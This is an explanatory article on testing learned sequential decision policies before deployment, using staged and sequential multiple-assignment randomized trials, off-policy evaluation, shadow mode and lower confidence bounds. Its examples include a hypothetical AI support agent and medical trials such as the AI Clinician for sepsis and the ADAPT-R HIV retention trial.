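# Staged Randomized Trials for Testing Learned Decision Policies Before Full Deployment

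## What is a learned sequential policy, and why test it in stages?

A learned sequential policy is a rule, learned from data by a computer, for making a series of decisions about one person or task, where each decision depends on what has happened so far. A program that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin through the day follows such a policy, and so does an AI agent that works through a customer's complaint. In a staged randomized trial, the people responsible for the policy randomly assign it some real cases, or some moments within a case, and give it more cases only when the results so far justify it. Most of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors treating addiction, depression or HIV have long had to choose a second treatment based on how the first one went.

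### The policy and its value

For example, a software company's support agent can open a customer's case with one of two approaches. Approach A, the current one, immediately proposes the most likely fix. Approach B, which is new, first asks the customer for logs and settings. If the problem persists, the agent either retries or hands the case to a human. The current policy eventually resolves 80% of cases, and the company hopes a newly trained policy will resolve 85%.

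Each customer's problem is a *case*, the unit that the policy handles from start to finish. A case here has up to two *decision points*: the opening and, if the problem persists, the choice between retrying and handing over. The *trajectory* of a case is the full record of what the agent observed, what it did and how the case ended. The *policy* is the rule that chooses each action based on the record so far. Its *value* is the average outcome if it handled every case, so the current policy has a value of 0.80.

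Medical statisticians call the same object a *dynamic treatment regime*. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define a regime as a sequence of decision rules, one per decision point, each of which takes a patient's history and returns a treatment. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, similarly define an AI agent's policy as a sequence of decision rules applied to the history of what the agent has perceived and done. The two fields developed separately and kept their own terms. The medical literature also uses "adaptive treatment strategy" and "adaptive intervention" for the same thing.

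Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, describe a trial of ways to keep HIV patients in care that gives a concrete example of a regime's value. Under one of its regimes, every patient receives text messages, and those who are two weeks or more late for a visit in the first year also receive a transport voucher. The others continue with messages alone. The value of this regime is the probability of viral suppression after two years if every patient had followed it. That differs from the probability if every patient had received messages, lapsed, and then received a voucher, since nobody can assign a lapse. A policy's value averages over all cases, including the many that go well early and never reach the later decisions.

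The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 fixed sequences of actions, and rules that choose each action based on earlier results add many more policies. This is a large part of why people use machine learning to search for a good policy, and also why no trial can give every candidate its own group of cases.

### Why the best opening may not begin the best policy

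An early action changes what the later ones have to work with. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the support agent's options perform like this:

| Opening | Resolved at once | Next step if unresolved | Share of the remainder resolved | Resolved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Retry | 30% | 72% |
| A | 60% | Hand over | 50% | 80% |
| B | 55% | Retry | 67% | 85% |
| B | 55% | Hand over | 50% | 77.5% |

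Approach B resolves fewer cases on first contact than A, 55% against 60%, but the logs it collects make a second attempt far more likely to work. A team that compared only first-contact resolution would keep A. So would a team that compared final outcomes but kept the existing second step, the handover, because A would then resolve 80% of cases and B 77.5%. A team would have to compare whole policies to find that opening with B and then retrying is the best of the four.

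Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, made this argument for medicine. The first treatment that does best when a standard treatment follows it need not be the best first treatment once doctors can also choose the follow-up well. Murphy also used a hypothetical study of alcohol dependence to show a less obvious way the same problem can arise. Patients start on either a drug or intensive behavioural therapy, and each treatment fails in 30% of the patients who start on it. The drug's failure rate is the same whatever the patient's circumstances. Half of all patients have orderly lives and half have chaotic ones, and the therapy fails in 10% of the first group and 50% of the second.

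So the people for whom therapy failed mostly lead chaotic lives, while those for whom the drug failed are an even mix of orderly and chaotic. Orderly patients do better when their treatment is stepped up, abstaining on 30% of days compared with 20% after a switch of treatment. Chaotic patients do better after a switch (15% compared with 10%). On average, then, stepping up is better after the drug fails (20% of days abstinent compared with 17.5%), and switching is better after therapy fails (15.8% compared with 13.3%). The first treatment changed which patients were still unwell at the second decision, but not how any given patient responds to the second treatment, and the doctors never recorded whether patients' lives were orderly or chaotic. The same can happen with a support agent if the cases still unresolved after B are harder than those still unresolved after A.

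### What randomization buys

Comparing the approaches using the company's existing records could be misleading. Suppose staff had been trying B by hand, mostly on difficult tickets. B would then look bad even if it was the better approach.

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the problem with an invented population of 20 heart patients. Seven of the 13 who received a transplant died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not receive one (43%). Yet transplants make no difference on average in this population, since ten of the 20 patients would have died if all had received one, and ten if none had. The death rates differ because 9 of the 13 transplant patients were in critical condition, compared with 3 of the 7 others.

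When decisions are made in sequence, the effect of a treatment is routinely confounded with the reasons for giving it. In Fast Track, a prevention programme for children with behavioural problems, a counsellor scored each family's functioning every semester, and the score set the number of home visits in the next one. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, a regression of the children's outcomes on total visits would mix up the effect of the visits with the need that prompted them.

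Assigning actions at random breaks the link, because the groups that get different actions then differ only by luck in everything else, including factors nobody recorded. The probabilities don't have to be equal, or the same for everyone, but the analyst does have to know them. For example, Hernán and Robins' 20 patients could have come from an experiment that gave transplants to 75% of critical patients and 50% of the rest.

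*Inverse probability weighting* uses them to remove the distortion by counting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of receiving the action it received. A critical patient had one chance in four of going without a transplant, so each critical patient who went without counts as four patients. A non-critical patient had an even chance, so each counts as two. Among those without a transplant, two critical patients and one non-critical patient died, so the weighted total is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 deaths in a population of 20. The same calculation for transplant patients gives 6 × 4/3 + 1 × 2, which is also 10. Both weighted risks are 50%, which matches the true risks.

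For a policy π with a single decision, the general formula is:

estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = π(hᵢ)] × yᵢ / p(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases, hᵢ is the information available in case i before the decision, aᵢ is the action taken and yᵢ is the outcome. The term p(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the trial picked that action given that information. The bracket equals 1 if the policy would have chosen the same action and 0 otherwise, so only matching cases count, and they are weighted to represent the rest. If a trial opened with B in 20% of support cases, each of those that matched the policy would count five times. With several decision points, the denominator is the product of the probabilities at each.

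The formula fails where a probability is zero. If the surgeons had given every critical patient a transplant, no weight could recover what happens to critical patients without one. *Positivity* requires that every action the tested policy might take after a given kind of history had some chance of following that history in the data. Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, note that a trial with fixed randomization probabilities meets this requirement by design. They apply it only to options that are feasible given the history. This matters for safety because a company can send every case involving a legal threat to a human without violating positivity, provided the new policy obeys the same rule. Analysts can also use a statistical model for actions missing from the data, as Wang and Tom point out, but the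 answer for those cases is then only as good as the model.

Randomized trials still rely on the assumption that how one case is handled does not affect another. If the new policy overloads the human support desk, customers under the old policy also wait longer, and the comparison makes the new policy look better than it is.

### From one coin toss to several

The extension from one decision to many began with James Robins, a physician by training and co-author of the textbook with the heart patients. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, he began working on the problem in 1982, prompted partly by the experience of adjusting patients' treatments as their condition and laboratory results changed. His 1986 paper analysed a trial that randomizes patients twice, with the probabilities in the second randomization depending on the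 first treatment and the response to it. Robins treated this as five trials, the original and one nested within each of the four combinations of treatment and response.

In *A design for testing clinical strategies*, Lavori and Dawson (2000) turned the idea into a practical proposal, in which a patient's response to one treatment changes the odds used to randomly assign the next. They expected patients with chronic illnesses to tolerate this better than fixed regimens, which many abandon. Murphy's 2005 paper built on their work and argued for the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, or SMART, which can randomize the same patient at each decision point. By then, trials of this type were already under way in depression and schizophrenia. Murphy saw them as a way to develop a regime, which a separate confirmatory trial would then compare with standard care. The use of such designs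 on AI agents dates only from 2025 and 2026.

### Luck, and the price of finding out

Randomization removes systematic differences between groups but leaves accidental ones, so a trial can find a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The *false positive rate* is the probability of declaring a difference between two policies that have the same value. Researchers usually hold it to 5% by convention. *Power* is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size, and researchers commonly aim for 80% or 90%.

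Small trials have little statistical power. Suppose the new support policy resolves 85% of cases and the old one resolves 80%, and the company tries each on 100 cases. With a false positive rate of 5%, the trial has only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference. The better policy will look worse about one time in six.

More cases would solve this problem, but each case involves a customer who needs help, and nobody yet knows whether the new policy works well. If the current policy always opens with A, the company's logs contain no trajectory that opens with B, and positivity fails completely. A simulation can generate such trajectories, but its customers behave as its builders assumed they would. Finding out how the policy performs in practice requires using it with real customers, which can do harm.

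Say the company handles 10,000 cases a month and the new policy resolves only 70% of them. Switching every case to the new policy would leave 1,000 more customers a month with an unsolved problem. Giving it 1% of cases, or 100 a month, would leave about ten more. A hundred cases are far too few to establish a five-point gain, but they would more often than not reveal a ten-point loss. A small trial is therefore better for detecting a bad policy than for confirming a good one, which is the main statistical reason for testing in stages. The early steps are used to detect serious failures while few people can be harmed, and the later, larger ones to measure the benefit. Ten unresolved support tickets are a nuisance, but ten wrong insulin doses could put people in hospital, so the early steps must be smaller when a failure does more harm.

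## What can be learned before the policy acts on anyone?

Without exposing anyone to a new policy, developers can run it on simulated cases, estimate its value from records collected under an older policy, or have it make recommendations on live cases without anyone following them. The AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, was tested in all three ways, and the argument over its results is well documented.

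Sepsis is an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a policy developed from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. The policy picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The learning algorithm scored a patient's survival as +100 and death as −100.

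### Simulated cases

A simulator is a model of how a case changes after each action, usually fitted to past records. The policy acts, the simulator generates what happens next, and the developer repeats this for thousands of cases. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes building several versions of a simulator, each with different assumptions about how the new setting differs from the old one. It also found that researchers had so far evaluated diagnostic agents built on language models only on simulated patients and benchmark cases.

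A simulator can closely match outcomes under the doctors' own policy and still be inaccurate for a new one. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported generating 2.5 million virtual patient trajectories from their model. The virtual patients were treated under the doctors' policy, which had also produced the original data. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. A new policy will sometimes choose actions that doctors rarely took with that kind of patient, and this match is only weak evidence that the model is accurate there.

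The error can be large. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned sepsis policies from the same hospital database and estimated their value with a fitted model. The estimate for the learned policy reached 70, on a scale where the doctors' policy scored about 30 and a score of 50 would mean that no patient died.

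Learning makes this worse, because an algorithm searching for the best policy tends to favor policies whose results the model overestimates. Gottesman's team found that learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had no data showing that withholding treatment was worse. A doctor reading the recommendations would spot the mistake at once. Simulation can catch such mistakes before they affect anyone, but a high simulated score is weak evidence of benefit.

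### Weighting past decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's value from data collected under a different policy. Its basic method, *importance sampling*, is inverse probability weighting extended to policies that may themselves choose at random. With n logged trajectories, the estimator is:

estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σᵢ Rᵢ × Πₜ [ π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) ]

Here Rᵢ is the outcome of trajectory i, and t runs over its decision points. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would have taken the logged action given the history, and the denominator is the probability that the old policy took it. The ratios multiply, so a trajectory gets a large weight if the new policy would have been much more likely than the old one to produce it. If positivity holds and the analyst knows the old policy's probabilities, the estimate is right on average.

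The estimate can still be useless in practice. Suppose each decision is a yes-or-no choice, the old policy made every choice by flipping a fair coin, and the new policy is deterministic. A trajectory counts only if all its actions match the new policy's. With ten decisions, the chance of a match is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and each matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,024. The table shows the results for a log of 10,000 cases when the new policy's true resolution rate is 85%.

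| Decisions per case | Share of trajectories that match | Expected matches | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2,500 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 312 | 5 points |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 29 points |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 | usually no match at all |

With ten decisions, 12 resolved cases among the matches would give an estimated resolution rate of 123%. Reducing the typical error to one percentage point would take 8.7 million cases.

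Analysts can reduce the problem in several ways. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the ten-decision example, this means averaging the outcomes of the ten matching cases, which cuts the typical error to about 11 points but introduces some bias in small samples. If outcomes are measured along the way, such as blood sugar after each insulin dose, analysts can weight each one using only the decisions that preceded it. This doesn't help with sepsis, where the outcome that matters comes at the end.

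The new policy may also resemble the old one. If the old policy already took the new policy's preferred action 90% of the time, 35% of ten-decision trajectories would match the new policy throughout. Off-policy evaluation therefore works much better for a modest revision than for a radically new policy.

A stronger assumption, that the current state of a case contains everything relevant about its past, lets the analyst compare how often the two policies reach each state instead of matching whole sequences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the best achievable error then grows polynomially with the number of decisions instead of exponentially. For a patient or a complicated support ticket, though, it is hard to know whether the state leaves out something important.

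### Adding a model of outcomes

Another approach is to predict what would have happened after the actions that the old policy didn't take. A *doubly robust* estimator starts from such predictions and uses weighted real outcomes to correct them. For a single decision it takes this form:

estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σᵢ { m(hᵢ, π(hᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(hᵢ)] × (yᵢ − m(hᵢ, aᵢ)) / p(aᵢ | hᵢ) }

The function m(h, a) is the model's predicted outcome after action a given history h. Suppose the support company randomly opened 200 of 1,000 cases with B, and its model predicts that B will resolve 90% of cases. Only 170 of the 200 were resolved, ten fewer than the predicted 180. Each of the 200 cases represents five of the 1,000, so the correction is −50 cases in 1,000, and the estimate falls from 90% to 85%.

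As Gazi and colleagues explain, the estimate converges to the true value if either the model or the probabilities are right. A good model's errors are usually smaller than the outcomes, so large weights distort the estimate less. When a policy makes several decisions, the estimator applies a correction at each one. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) extended the method in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude.

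The double protection is most reliable when the logged actions came from a randomized trial, because the analyst then knows the action probabilities exactly and a bad model only makes the estimate less precise. With ordinary records, the analyst has to estimate both the probabilities and the model, and both can be wrong. If no logged trajectory follows the new policy to the end, the method also has no data to correct the model's later predictions.

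### A lower bound as a condition for release

An estimate of 85% is a poor reason to release a policy if its true value could easily be 60%. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed judging a policy by a lower confidence bound, a figure that the policy's true value will exceed with, say, 95% confidence. The company would release the new policy only if this bound was higher than the current policy's value. Their companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), presented an algorithm that lets the user set a minimum performance and the maximum probability of returning a policy that falls below it.

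Ordinary formulas for such bounds are too loose to be useful here because they depend on the largest possible weighted outcome. Thomas's team used a toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with 20 decisions per trajectory. The largest possible weighted outcome was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 trajectories was around 316. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound, put the policy's value at no less than −5,831,000, although the value had to be between 0 and 1.

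Their solution was to clip every weighted outcome at a threshold c. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the clipped average is also one for the true value. With a single threshold, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is:

lower bound = Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the clipped outcomes. A high threshold c makes the last term large, and a low one reduces the mean too much. The researchers used a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, since using the same data for both would undermine the guarantee. In the car problem, this produced a 95% lower bound of 0.154, close to the average weighted outcome of 0.191.

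Even this bound needs a great deal of data. Thomas and colleagues also built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086, a 12% improvement. The bound needed 2 million trajectories to exceed the old policy's value, and then only narrowly, at 0.077. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a support company with 10,000 cases a month would need almost 17 years to collect that many trajectories.

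Later methods need less data or cover more situations. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes approximate bounds based on the bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly redraws trajectories from the log, recalculates the estimate each time and takes a low percentile of the results. These bounds give up the exact guarantee. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) combined real and synthetic trajectories, using the real ones to correct bias in the synthetic ones. Their intervals contained the true values in tests on inventory management, robotics, simulated sepsis treatment and hospital records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes other bounds that remain valid when the analyst uses them to choose among policies.

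*Hi-CoLA* (2026), a method for controlling buses that can leave their fixed route, still uses the original bound to label training data for a neural network. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to write inventory policies, replays them on historical data and screens them with confidence intervals. Replay suits inventory unusually well because what customers want mostly doesn't depend on what the shop ordered. It is less suited to medical treatment, where a patient's next blood pressure depends on the last dose. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped".

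*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes off-policy evaluation as a "natural deployment gate", in which a narrow interval above the old policy's value suggests that deployment is safe. This interpretation is sound when the probabilities of the logged actions are known and enough of those actions match the new policy's choices, but ordinary medical records meet neither condition.

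### The AI Clinician's evidence

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. This is risky because if each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, about 25 of the 500 will be, and choosing the highest favours those. To guard against this, the researchers tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. On a scale where survivors score 100 and deaths −100, a value of 84.5 implies a mortality of at most 8%. Hospital mortality in those records was 16.4%, so for the estimate to be right, the policy would have had to at least halve deaths.

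New data protects against lucky selection but not against unmeasured confounding, because doctors may act on signs that are never recorded in the database. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such factor. Komorowski and two other AI Clinician researchers co-wrote that paper, which appeared six months before the AI Clinician was published. In it, they evaluated a different policy, learned in a similar way.

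Of 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients were also atypical, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Under one weighted estimator, never treating anyone looked like the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were those healthy enough to need neither drug.

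Small design choices also had large effects. Gottesman's team sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy that chose treatments by cluster. They then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on just 26% of treatment choices. A doubly robust estimator rated a learned policy above the doctors' policy, but its outcome model had biased the estimate upward. An estimator that used no such model showed no advantage.

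The AI Clinician's developers had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman's team plotted the same relationship for their own policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three plots showed the lowest mortality where the actual and recommended doses agreed. Most of the recommended doses were small, and patients who received small doses were less sick to begin with.

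In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for directly recommending doses to patients, and that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that their policy did not share the never-treat policy's bias towards healthy patients, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to fairly common actions. In 513 of the model's 750 patient states, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended action. This restriction is a sensible safeguard for a single decision, but if three decisions in a row each had a 5% chance of matching, only one trajectory in 8,000 would match all three. They accepted that little can be inferred where their policy differs from what doctors did.

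Some studies still stop at this point. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) used the records of 1,181 patients with this bowel disease to learn a policy for adjusting the intensity of herbal treatment. They estimated the policy's average reward at 0.552, compared with 0.063 for the clinicians' actual choices, but they used a learned model to estimate the rewards for treatments that patients never received. The ±0.018 margin doesn't cover errors in that model's assumptions.

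Li and colleagues also found that 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit when the clinician's choice had agreed with the policy, compared with 59.6% when it had not. The policy raises treatment intensity as a marker of inflammation rises, so some of the agreement may come from patients with little inflammation and light treatment, who would probably have stayed well anyway. Li and colleagues say that the policy needs prospective evaluation before routine use.

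### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, also called a silent trial, the policy makes recommendations from live data, and the developers record them without letting them influence anyone's care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) notes that this exposes the system to the mix of cases and the working conditions it would encounter in use, which old training data may not reflect. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using this stage to check whether data are missing, how quickly the system responds and how often patients are unlike those in its training data.

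These checks can uncover serious faults. For instance, the AI Clinician's original evaluation used some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. A policy that relied on such results would not have them in live operation.

The AI Clinician's developers later ran it in shadow mode, showing batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors. According to Veeva's trial-registry page *AI Clinician XP2*, this let them connect the system to electronic health records and check its safety on current British patients. The next study was to run it in real time. The registry page lists 64 planned participants and an unknown status, and was last updated in February 2023.

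Shadow mode is a better test of predictions than of policies. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a model that silently predicted how long children would stay in hospital for 1,052 admissions over six months. Its developers could score every prediction because they could observe each child's actual stay regardless of what the model predicted. When a policy recommends an action that staff don't take, nobody can observe what that action would have led to. Developers can count how often the policy agrees with staff, but a policy that always agreed would not improve on staff decisions.

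The problem grows with each further decision. Suppose the new support policy runs in shadow mode and recommends opening with B, asking for logs, while staff propose a fix as usual. If the fix fails, the policy has to recommend a next step without the logs it would have requested. Its advantage was supposed to come from retrying with those logs, but no case in shadow mode reaches that step. Shadow mode also can't show whether an early mistake by the policy would make a case harder and lead to another mistake, or how customers and staff would react to the policy's actions.

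*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor AI, found that shadow-mode evaluation, also called a silent trial, is not yet standardised. "Passed a silent trial" can therefore mean anything from a check that the software runs to a careful review of its recommendations.

### Enough for a first small exposure

The support company has no logged case that opens with B, so it can learn nothing about its new policy's value from off-policy evaluation. A simulator can still show whether the policy gets stuck in loops or promises refunds it can't grant. In shadow mode, experienced staff can read the policy's recommendations on real tickets and flag any that would do harm. Passing these checks would not show that the policy resolves 85% of cases, or even that it matches the current 80%.

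It could justify trying the policy on a hundred cases, few enough to limit the harm if the policy does badly, with the riskiest actions disabled and a human ready to take over. *AI as an intervention* (2025) also treats silent trials and off-policy evaluation as preparation for a randomized trial. Where past records do cover the new policy's actions, with known probabilities and many matching cases, a lower bound on the new policy's value that exceeds the current policy's value could support a somewhat larger first step. If the company picks its hundred cases at random, it also gets its first trajectories that start with B, with known probabilities, which it can use in later off-policy estimates.

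## How does a trial that randomizes people more than once test a policy?

If the support company opened a hundred random cases with B, it would get its first data on that opening. But if staff then handed every unresolved case to a human, as they do now, the company would learn nothing about retrying, and the best policy in the earlier example was to open with B and then retry. A SMART (sequential multiple assignment randomized trial) provides the missing data by randomizing a case again when it reaches the second decision.

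### Two randomizations, eight regimes

In *Behavioral cancer pain intervention dosing*, Somers, Winger and colleagues (2023) used a SMART to study how much pain-coping training women with breast cancer need. They enrolled 327 women whose worst pain was above 5 out of 10 and randomly assigned about half to five training sessions and the rest to one.

Five to eight weeks later the researchers measured the women's pain again. A woman whose pain had fallen by more than 30% counted as a responder, and the researchers randomly assigned her to either a maintenance dose of training or no more training. They randomly assigned each of the other women to either a maintenance dose or an increased one. The second randomization happens within each response group because the sensible options differ. For example, increasing the training makes little sense for someone who is already much better.

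Researchers have to fix the response measure before the trial starts because it is part of the regime they are testing. A clinic that adopts the winning regime would have to sort its own patients by the same 30% rule. If the trial's staff had judged response by impression, other clinics could not follow the regime.

The trial has two first treatments, two options for responders and two for everyone else, which combine into eight complete policies, called *embedded regimes*. Norwood and colleagues describe one that starts with five sessions, then gives responders nothing more and everyone else five more sessions. A responder who had five sessions and then nothing fits this regime. She also fits the regime that is identical except that non-responders get only a maintenance dose, because she never reached that branch. Every woman fits two of the eight regimes, so about 82 women fit each one.

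As Norwood and colleagues point out, a SMART with fixed odds is equivalent to a trial that randomly assigns each patient one of the eight regimes at the start. It can therefore estimate the value of a whole policy while randomizing only one step at a time. Most SMARTs keep their odds fixed, but some trials, such as I-SPY2.2 in breast cancer, change them as results come in.

At the first measurement, five sessions had reduced pain by 28.5% on average and one session by 14.8%. Somers and colleagues found no differences between the treatment sequences shortly after the second dose, but did find some six months later (p = 0.027), though that result doesn't show which sequence was best. The women who started with five sessions still had less pain at six months, but the difference just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The trial was small for the number of regimes it contained,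 and the change in pain varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 72 percentage points in the one-session group.

### Why some cases count double

Suppose the support company runs a SMART on 1,000 cases. A coin toss decides whether each case opens with A or B, and a second toss decides whether an unresolved case gets a retry or goes to a human. The company checks every case a month later, because some fixes don't last.

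With new invented figures, 500 cases open with B. The agent resolves 300 of them immediately, and 95% of these are still fine a month later. Of the 200 unresolved cases, 100 go to a human, and 70 of those end well.

The company wants to know the value of the policy "open with B, then hand over if unresolved". The 300 resolved cases and the 100 handed over all match it. Inverse probability weighting counts each resolved case as two cases, because one coin toss had to match the policy, and each case handed to a human as four, because two tosses had to match.

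| Cases that match the policy | Number | Ended well | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved at once | 300 | 285 | 2 | 600 | 570 |
| Unresolved, handed over | 100 | 70 | 4 | 400 | 280 |
| Total | 400 | 355 | | 1,000 | 850 |

The policy's estimated value is 850/1,000, or 0.85. A direct calculation gives the same result. 60% of cases are resolved at once, and 95% of those end well. Of the other 40%, 70% end well. The value is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.85.

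A plain average of the 400 matching cases gives 355/400, or 0.89. This is too high because the trial sent half of the unresolved cases to the other branch. Unresolved cases would make up 40% of all cases if the policy were in use, but they are only 25% of the matching cases.

The size of the error depends partly on the trial's design. If the company had split the unresolved cases three ways, the plain average would have been 0.90 for the same policy. The error could also lead the company to replace its current policy with a worse one, as it would if the current policy's value were 0.87.

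The 300 quickly resolved cases also match "open with B, then retry", so they count towards both policies. *Comparison of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with An Ordinal Outcome* (Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2018) calls two such policies *shared-path* regimes. Policies that open differently share no cases and are *distinct-path* regimes.

Sharing makes good use of the data, but a comparison between the two B policies then depends entirely on the 200 unresolved cases. Suppose 85 of the 100 retried cases end well. Retrying then beats handing over by 15 percentage points among unresolved cases, but by only six points in value (0.91 compared with 0.85), because only 40% of cases are unresolved.

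### What a two-arm trial can answer

The company could instead assign each case at the start to the old policy or the new one, let that policy make every decision, and compare the averages. This simpler trial would show whether the new policy, as it stands, is better than the old one. With an even split, 500 of the 1,000 cases would follow the new policy, and all would count equally. In the SMART, only 400 cases inform the estimate for "open with B, then hand over", and their unequal weights make that estimate somewhat less precise than 400 equally weighted cases would.

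If the new policy lost, however, the company couldn't tell from a two-arm trial whether the opening or the follow-up caused the loss, or whether the new follow-up would work better after the old opening. A SMART is designed to answer these questions, but it requires the company to use every branch on real customers, including combinations that nobody expects to win.

So the choice depends mostly on how finished the policy is. A team still deciding what its agent should do at two or three important moments would learn more from a SMART, but a two-arm trial is usually better once the team has a trained policy and wants to know whether to release it.

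### Learning on one set of cases, testing on another

The two designs also work well in sequence, as Murphy intended. Rose, Laber and colleagues (2019) call this approach "estimate-and-validate" in *Sample Size Calculations for SMARTs*. Researchers first use the SMART's data to estimate the best policy, which can be more detailed than any of the embedded regimes, for example retrying only if the customer has sent complete logs. They then hold the policy fixed and compare it directly with standard care on new cases.

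The new cases are necessary because using the same data to choose a policy and to measure it inflates the result. Suppose retrying and handing over each succeed in 70% of unresolved cases. If the company tries each on 100 cases, one will usually look better by luck, and the better-looking one will have an observed success rate of about 73% on average.

Now suppose the company sorts its unresolved cases into ten kinds of ticket and, for each kind, picks the option that did better. With only ten cases per option for each kind, luck affects the results much more. The chosen options will show an average success rate of about 78%. The estimated value of the whole policy rises from 85% to 88%, even though the options work equally well. In a fresh trial the same policy would score 85% on average, because the luck that led the company to choose it doesn't carry over to new cases.

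A learning algorithm can search through far more than ten rules, so it can produce much more inflation. Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable, especially where two options are nearly tied and a small change in the data would reverse the recommendation. The company could learn on half of its cases and test on the other half, but that would leave fewer cases for each.

Rose and colleagues also note drawbacks of estimate-and-validate: a second trial takes time and money, and the policy it tests may be far from the best one if the SMART was too small to be informative. Researchers usually make a SMART just large enough for a simple comparison, such as between two fixed treatment sequences, and treat the search for the best policy as exploratory. Rose and colleagues knew of no exception. They propose making the first trial large enough to detect the best policy's advantage over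 standard care and, with high probability, to find a policy close to the best.

The second trial is a much smaller burden for a software company than for doctors who must follow patients for years, because the company may need only another month or two of cases.

### ADAPT-R

The earlier example of a regime's value came from an HIV trial called ADAPT-R. It enrolled its first patients in Kenya in March 2015, and its researchers were still collecting outcome data in November 2020. *Adaptive Strategies for Retention in Care among Persons Living with HIV* (Geng, Odeny and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's results for 1,809 adults who had recently started treatment.

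The researchers first randomly assigned each patient to standard counselling, weekly text messages, or a transport voucher of 400 Kenyan shillings (about $3) for each visit made on time. Patients who were 14 days or more late for a visit in the first year had *lapsed*, and the researchers randomized them again to one of three ways of bringing them back:

- standard outreach by phone and in person
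- text messages and vouchers together
- a peer navigator, a lay health worker who helped with whatever was keeping the patient away

Some patients on messages or vouchers completed the year without a lapse, and the researchers randomly assigned them to continue or stop. Patients who did well on standard counselling had nothing to stop, so they continued it. This gives three regimes that start with standard counselling, six that start with messages and six that start with vouchers, or 15 in all.

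Vouchers did best in the first year, when 79.7% of the patients who received them stayed in care without a lapse, compared with 70.7% under standard counselling. But among patients who had done well on vouchers, stopping them made lapses more likely. Of those who continued, 83.5% completed another year without a lapse, compared with 60.3% of those who stopped. Stopping text messages made no clear difference.

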